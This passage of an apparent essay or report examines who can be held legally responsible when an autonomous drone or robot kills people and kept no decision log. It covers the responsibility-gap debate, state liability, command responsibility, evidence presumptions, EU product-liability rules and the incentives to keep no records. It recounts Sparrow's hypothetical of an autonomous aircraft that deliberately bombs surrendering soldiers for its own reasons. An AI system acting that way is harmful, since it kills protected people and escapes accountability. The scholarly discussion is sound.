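In what is probably the most realistic arrangement, a national inspector holds the keys, a national court can order their use, and an international body holds the hashes of the pre-launch records. A government could still refuse to show the record of the strike on the bus. But if the international body also held the register linking serial numbers to hashes, the government could not credibly say that no record had ever existed.

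## Who can be held responsible when there is no record?

Suppose the drone that hit the bus had kept no log and the major had written nothing down before launch. Investigators looking into the deaths of the four villagers would have only a motor with a serial number and whatever people were willing to tell them.

Whether a court can hold someone responsible without a record depends on what it has to prove. Some philosophers argue that nobody would deserve blame even if the record were complete.

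### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to act differently. An ordinary machine comes with a manual, written or understood, that describes how it will behave. Anyone who uses the machine accordingly takes over both control of it and responsibility for it. For example, a man who burns down his house with a candle is at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

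Machines that learn during use upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines a robot pet that discovers it can save battery power by galloping, and then runs into a child. The manufacturer didn't program it to gallop, and the parents had no way of knowing that it would. His general argument rests on five claims:

1. Programmers lose control of the finished product as they move from writing rules to training networks and evolving software.
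2. A machine's surroundings increasingly shape its behaviour.
3. A machine that learns while it works has to make mistakes while it works.
4. People often can't supervise it, because it is too fast, knows more than they do, or works where no expert is available.
5. Society won't give up such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same jobs.

Andreas Matthias concludes that in a growing class of cases "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them, and that blaming someone anyway would be unjust.

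Matthias's argument is weaker for machines that stop learning before anyone uses them. Their developers can test them and estimate, for example, how often a drone's image recognition mistakes a bus for a lorry. Matthias anticipates this objection and replies that such an estimate doesn't rule out a particular error. But people often deserve blame for taking a risk even when they can't predict the result, like a driver who overtakes on a blind bend without knowing what is coming.

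Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, takes the problem to war. In his example, an autonomous aircraft bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. It does so deliberately and for reasons of its own, perhaps because guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow considers three candidates for blame and rejects them all:

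- The programmer may have warned the buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and can no more control a system built to make its own choices than parents can control children who have left home.
- The commander accepted a risk by launching the aircraft, much as an artillery officer accepts that shells may land off target. But if the machine really chooses its own targets, the commander's orders don't determine what it does.
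- The machine can't suffer, so nobody can punish it.

Sparrow also holds that a war can be just only if somebody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, and concludes that armies should not use such weapons. He compares the weapons to child soldiers, who make real choices but are not fully responsible for them.

His argument is about weapons more sophisticated than those now in use, and he accepts that existing weapons are enough like artillery for the commander to remain responsible. The drones that Russia sent against Zaporizhzhia could apparently match camera images to a list of target types, but they seem much more like artillery than like his imaginary aircraft, so his argument does not excuse the people who launched them.

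### Replies to Matthias and Sparrow

One answer is to blame whoever chose to use the machine. *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, by Champagne and Tonkens, suggests a "blank check", in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. This would give a forum somebody to question, but it doesn't show that the person deserves punishment, because people can agree to take the blame for acts they aren't guilty of. A minister who signed for 10,000 drones might also treat the signature as a formality.

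Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, argues that control over a weapon is spread across its whole life, among programmers, the workers who label training data, and the people who choose targets with the help of software. On this view, an error is usually a chain of human and mechanical errors, and it is a mistake to look for one person who controlled everything. This description seems right, but each person's share of the error may be so small that no court would convict anyone.

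Bo was replying to Kevin Jon Heller, a legal scholar who thinks the accountability gap is not unique to autonomous weapons. A human soldier who kills civilians by honest mistake commits no war crime either, so Heller thinks autonomous weapons are a concern only if they leave a larger gap than soldiers do. Bo accepts that the gap already exists for soldiers but sees no reason to treat it as inevitable. Heller's comparison also leaves out a difference in evidence, since investigators can ask a soldier about a decision but have no similar way to learn why a drone without logs acted as it did.

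A third reply is to give up on blame and make somebody pay without proof of fault. Human Rights Watch (2015) explains that punishment deters others and gives victims the satisfaction of seeing a guilty party condemned, which a payment may not do.

The missing record matters less to this debate than one might expect.

| Argument | Does it depend on a missing record? | What a perfect log could add |
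| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody could control what the machine learned | No | Whether it had learned anything new, or a person had given the command |
| Programmer, commander and machine all escape blame | No | The machine's reasons |
| Blame whoever deployed it | No, if other evidence identifies that person | The settings they chose |
| Trace control back through design | Partly | Which component failed, and so whose work to examine |
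| Make someone pay without proof of fault | No, if other evidence identifies the machine's owner | Whether the victim or another machine contributed |

Sparrow stipulates that there was no targeting error and that the aircraft had reasons for what it did, so his argument would hold even if the log were complete. But he also says that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and what the reasons were. Without a record, they may never learn the reasons, even if a court convicts somebody.

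For Matthias, a log matters mainly for deciding which cases are responsibility gaps. In one of his examples, a vehicle on Mars falls into a hole, and the log would show whether a technician on Earth or the vehicle's own software steered it there. Without the log, a technician who steered carelessly could blame the software, and people might mistake ordinary negligence for a responsibility gap.

### Making states pay

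In *War Torts*, Crootof (2016) argues that an autonomous weapon could destroy a village without anyone having committed a war crime, because war crimes require a person to act wilfully, which usually means intentionally or recklessly. A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim compensation. Crootof proposes that states should be liable for "war torts", meaning serious violations of the laws of war, whether or not any individual is guilty of a crime.

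Crootof favours strict liability for autonomous weapons, under which whoever causes the harm has to pay even if they took every reasonable precaution. Under negligence, the usual alternative, a victim would have to prove that someone failed to take care and that this failure caused the harm, which she considers nearly impossible with such weapons. She also argues that strict liability gives states a reason to use the weapons less. Under negligence, an army that took reasonable care could launch a thousand drones and not have to pay for the accidents that still happened.

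Her proposal needs very little information about the machine's decision. In the case of the bus, the villagers' families would have to show that the drone belonged to a particular army, that it killed their relatives, and that the attack was a serious violation. The serial number on the motor might be enough to prove ownership.

| Route | What someone has to prove | The bus strike without a log |
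| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict liability for all harm to civilians (proposed) | The state's weapon caused the harm | Probably provable, if the motor identifies the army |
| State responsibility (existing law) | The same, and that the state broke international law | Uncertain, because an honest mistake may be lawful |
| War crime by a commander (existing law) | A serious violation, with the required state of mind | Provable only with evidence of what the major knew or intended |

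Existing law makes a state responsible for violations by its armed forces and requires it to make full reparation. Lawyers disagree about how easily this covers autonomous weapons. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026) says it is difficult to attribute a machine's unpredictable actions to a state. Crootof would attribute them to the state that fielded the weapon. Her view is more convincing, because soldiers launched the drone on the state's behalf, and the state would be responsible if they fired a shell that landed in the wrong place.

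It is harder to show that the state broke the law, which Bo and colleagues identify as a problem when the harm is unintended. An army may lawfully attack a bus that it reasonably believes to be a military lorry. Without a log, the victims' families may not be able to show whether the software made an understandable error in fog or the army deployed it knowing that it was unreliable.

Crootof (2022), in a second article with the main title *War Torts*, would remove this difficulty by having states pay for both lawful and unlawful acts that harm civilians. That would be a large change, since states currently owe nothing for lawful harm and victims of unlawful harm often receive nothing either (Hathaway and Squires, 2026, *War Hazards Compensation for Civilians*). According to Lawfare's *The Case for War Torts*, neither international criminal law nor the law of state responsibility gives individual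 victims a right to compensation. The International Criminal Court can order a person to pay reparations only after convicting them.

Crootof is optimistic that states would agree to pay, mainly because they often object more to accepting blame than to paying compensation. The United States offered compensation soon after the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner, though it never admitted fault. It also paid about $32 million to injured civilians and bereaved families in Afghanistan and Iraq between 2001 and the spring of 2007. But these payments were voluntary, and a state can stop making them whenever it likes. A state that can choose when to pay has little reason to accept a duty to pay strangers after every accident, so getting states to agree is probably harder than Crootof suggests.

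The Lieber Institute notes that victims who sue in domestic courts often face state immunity, the rule that generally prevents one country's courts from hearing claims against another, and that the evidence may be classified.

### What the commander knew

A criminal court trying a military commander over a drone's actions needs to know much less about the drone than about the commander. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, he is guilty if subordinates under his effective control commit crimes, he knew or should have known about them, and he failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them.

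The Lieber Institute says that this doctrine fails for autonomous weapons because it presupposes control over human subordinates, but also that a commander who deploys a weapon with foreseeable, serious targeting defects could be liable under it. These claims are hard to reconcile, and the first is the better reading of the existing rule. A drone can't commit a crime, so there is no subordinate's crime for the major to prevent. The rule would fit better if he had ignored an operator who was deliberately sending drones to attack buses.

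Prosecutors would more likely have to treat the attack as the major's own act. If he listed buses as targets because he wanted to kill civilians, the case is simple. If he only ignored a serious risk, the outcome depends on whether recklessness is enough for a war crime, which Bo and colleagues describe as disputed. Ordinary carelessness is generally not enough, although a state can still discipline an officer for it.

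None of these states of mind would appear in the drone's log. A prosecutor could look for evidence elsewhere:

- test reports that showed how often the recogniser confused buses with lorries, with a list of the people who received them
- warnings from operators, lawyers or the manufacturer
- reports of earlier strikes on the wrong targets
- training records that covered the weapon's known limits
- orders, messages and witnesses from the hours before the launch
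- what the major did afterwards, such as suspending the weapon or launching ten more

The major's responsibility would depend heavily on when he learned of the risk. Suppose a test report found that the recogniser mistook 8 in every 100 buses for military lorries. If the major received the report on Monday and sent the drone over a bus route on Thursday, he knew about the risk. If the report was still in an engineer's inbox on Thursday, he may not have known, and the prosecutor would ask why nobody had forwarded it.

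Logs still matter indirectly, because commanders learn about a weapon's faults from records of its earlier missions. If none of an army's drones keeps a log, nobody finds out that they have been hitting buses, and the next commander can truthfully say that he didn't know. A missing record from one flight can therefore protect people who had nothing to do with that flight.

### Holding missing evidence against someone

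When a party fails to produce evidence it should have produced, a court can conclude that the evidence would have hurt that party. This is called an adverse inference, and courts have long used it. In *Armory v Delamirie*, an English case of 1722, a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith's shop, where the apprentice kept its stones. The court told the jury to assume that the stones were of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced them.

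Modern rules are more cautious about penalising a party for lost computer data. In US federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when electronic information that a party should have preserved for a lawsuit is lost because the party did not take reasonable steps to keep it, and the information cannot be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to repair that harm. The judge must find that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence before telling a jury to presume that the information was unfavourable to that party, or deciding the case against it.

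This rule covers only the loss of information that once existed, so it does not apply to a machine that never kept a log. A company that fears lawsuits is therefore safer designing its robot to record nothing than recording everything and deleting the file after an accident. The rule would also have been an awkward fit for *Benavides v. Tesla*, because an expert recovered the data.

A claimant can lack evidence even when the system has a recorder. The Third Circuit, a US federal appeals court, described a product liability case in which a claimant named Coates alleged that an airbag had gone off by itself. The car's airbag module had recorded no deployment and no crash, and neither side could explain why. The module contained old fault codes, but Coates's expert could not say what they meant. He proposed taking the module apart to find out, but nobody did.

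### The European Union's new rules on defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) goes further to help claimants by treating software as a product and making manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. It will apply to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. EU countries must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. Less than four months before that deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, while twelve others had drafts.

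Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can have the court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must keep the disclosure proportionate and protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which might have helped Coates's expert with the fault codes.

Article 10 requires a claimant, such as a man suing the manufacturer of a delivery robot that broke his leg, to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. In some cases, the court must presume part of this.

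| Situation | What the court does |
| --- | --- |
| The manufacturer has the log but doesn't disclose it as required | Presumes that the robot was defective |
| The law required the robot to have a logging function, and it had none | Presumes that the robot was defective |
| The law required no log, and none exists | Presumes a defect only if proof is excessively difficult and the man shows that a defect is likely |

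If the man establishes a defect and such defects typically cause his kind of injury, the court also presumes that the defect caused the injury. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

The rule about a missing logging function comes from the preamble, which gives such a gap as an example of a breached safety requirement. Under Article 10 itself, the breached requirement must be meant to protect against the kind of damage that occurred. A manufacturer could argue that a logging rule helps investigators and doesn't protect pedestrians. The preamble is a good answer to that argument, but it doesn't bind courts the way an article does. The presumption will also apply in few cases at first, because the AI Act's logging duties don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

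The directive has gaps even where a log once existed. Article 9 covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal". If the company that runs the robot holds the log, its manufacturer may have nothing to disclose, and the directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. The man has three years to sue from the time he knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and whom to sue, but the AI Act's basic minimum for keeping logs is six months. A manufacturer that lawfully deleted the log in month seven could argue that it had not failed to disclose anything. National courts will have to decide whether to accept that argument.

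The directive does not cover claims that someone used a well-made robot carelessly. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and presume causation under certain conditions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* (2025). In February 2025, the Commission said it would probably withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement among governments, according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page records the formal withdrawal that October. A man who blames the delivery company for sending a well-made robot into a crowd therefore has to rely on national law for help with evidence.

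### When a state holds the evidence

International courts faced a similar problem long before autonomous weapons. In October 1946, two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters near Corfu, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain took Albania to the International Court of Justice but could not prove who had laid the mines. The court decided the Corfu Channel case in 1949.

The court refused to reverse the burden of proof. Albania's control of its waters did not by itself show that it knew about the mines. But that control kept Britain from getting direct evidence, so the court allowed Britain to rely more freely on inference, as long as the facts left no room for reasonable doubt. Albania had been watching the strait closely, and naval experts concluded that lookouts on the coast would have seen anyone laying mines. The court decided that Albania must have known about the mines and should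 have warned the ships.

In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for mine explosions in its waters without establishing who laid the mines. This is encouraging for cases with no machine record, because a state's knowledge can be enough to make it responsible even if the immediate act remains unexplained. If an army kept launching the same type of drone after reports that it was hitting buses, a court might infer that the army knew about the fault, although it could not infer what the last drone had identified.

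In the same case, the court was cautious about secrecy. It asked Britain for certain naval orders, and when Britain refused to produce them, the judges declined to draw any conclusion from the refusal.

The European Court of Human Rights has gone further. *Salman v. Turkey* (2000) concerned a man who entered police custody in apparent good health and died there. The court held that when the authorities alone know what happened, they must provide a satisfactory explanation. In *Akkum and Others v. Turkey* (2005), where the government had withheld documents, the court applied similar reasoning to people killed during a military operation in an area under the authorities' control.

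This reasoning only partly applies to an unlogged drone. The army that launched it is probably the only party that knows its settings and purpose, but that army may not control the place where the drone landed, and the other side may have the wreckage. A fair rule would make each side explain what it alone could know. For example, the launching army would have to account for the target list and the tests, but not for who was on the bus.

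Neither court can help unless it has jurisdiction. Albania had accepted the International Court of Justice's authority in the Corfu case. Russia stopped being a party to the European Convention on Human Rights in September 2022, so the families of the three people killed in Zaporizhzhia can't use *Salman* against it in Strasbourg.

### When it pays to keep no log

The rules on missing evidence also affect whether anyone makes a record. Suppose, using illustrative figures throughout, that a company's robot causes a loss of €10 million. With a log, there is a 60% chance that a court will hold the company liable. Without one, the chance is 10%, because the claimant can prove very little.

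| Situation | Chance of liability | Average cost to the company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log kept | 60% | €6 million |
| No log, ordinary rules | 10% | €1 million |
| No log, fault presumed | 80% | €8 million |

Under ordinary rules, keeping no log saves the company an average of €5 million per accident. A penalty for having no log would make keeping one cheaper only if it exceeded €5 million, assuming the company always had to pay it. If the authorities imposed it only half the time, it would have to exceed €10 million, which is more than the loss itself.

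A presumption of fault gives the company a reason to keep a log, even without a penalty. The company now has to prove that it was careful, which is hard without a log, so its chance of liability rises to 80% in this example. Keeping a log therefore saves it €2 million. The presumption would work at any figure above 60%, which is the company's chance of liability with a log.

A careful company that would be liable in 20% of cases with a log and 10% without one also saves money under ordinary rules by recording nothing. If a presumption raised its chance of liability without a log to 50%, keeping the log would save it €3 million per accident. Careful companies could gain the most from a presumption because they have good evidence to show.

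Under strict liability, a company has to pay whenever its robot causes harm, so it gains almost nothing by hiding the reason. But the company also has less need for a log to defend itself, and the claimant has less reason to ask for one. Victims would be compensated but might never find out why the accident happened. If people also want an explanation, the law needs to give companies a separate duty to record their systems' decisions.

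A presumption is suitable only for civil claims, because criminal courts must presume that the accused is innocent. A missing file is not a good enough reason to imprison the major for killing four people.

### A duty to record

The Lieber Institute proposes mandatory logging for autonomous weapons, but a duty without a penalty would do little to change the incentive to avoid keeping records. A legislature could instead make it an offence to deploy a dangerous autonomous system without a record, even if no one is hurt. A robot or car would need a working decision log, while a record made before launch could be enough for a one-way drone.

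An offence of deploying a robot that keeps no log would be easy to prove. An inspector would only have to open the robot and find no log, without working out what it had decided. Somebody has to approve the deployment, so there would also be a person to hold responsible. Similarly, automated lane-keeping software is already not allowed to start if the car's recorder isn't working.

Inspectors could act before an accident, so the fine could be much smaller. Suppose a robot has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing the €10 million loss. Under ordinary rules, keeping no log saves an average of €5,000 a year, and if logging costs €1,000 a year, the total saving is €6,000. If inspectors check one robot in 20 each year, a fine of more than €120,000 would outweigh that saving. A penalty imposed only after accidents would have to exceed €6 million, which many small companies could never pay.

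The most serious objection to holding a company responsible for a missing record is that records can be lost innocently. Memory cards fail, fires destroy recorders, and a company may lose a log that would have cleared it. The offence should therefore concern the decision to deploy the machine, so that a company that checked its recorder in the morning would be innocent even if a fire destroyed it that afternoon. In civil claims, the company should be able to rebut the presumption against it with maintenance records or a hash of the log deposited before the loss.

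Some companies would still be treated unfairly, because they did nothing wrong but can't prove it. If 2 logs in 100 are lost accidentally and each loss raises the company's average cost from €6 million to €8 million, the extra cost averages €40,000 per accident. An insurer could spread that cost, but this wouldn't remove the unfairness. Leaving the cost with the victim seems worse, since the victim had no control over the recorder.

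The duty to keep records would burden small operators more than large ones. Storage is cheap, but a farmer with one spraying drone has no staff to check logs or answer requests for them. Lawmakers could put most of the burden on manufacturers by requiring them to sell each machine with a recorder that runs by default and warns the owner when it fails. They could also exempt machines that are unlikely to hurt anyone. Exempting all small businesses would be a mistake, because a heavy robot is just as dangerous in a small business as in a large one.

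Prosecutors might also let the minor offence take the place of the serious one. After a death, they might accept a guilty plea for having no log, because that is quick and certain, and close the case. The bereaved family would see a conviction without learning why the death happened. Having no log should be an additional charge, and a conviction for it should not prevent anyone from investigating the death.

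The offence of launching without a record has almost no force against a state that rejects outside jurisdiction. Ukraine could require its own units to make a record before every launch and punish officers who didn't. It could not easily apply that law to Russian officers, even captured ones, because the laws of war generally protect enemy soldiers from prosecution for fighting unless they commit war crimes. A treaty could make launching without a record an international offence, but only for the states that joined it.
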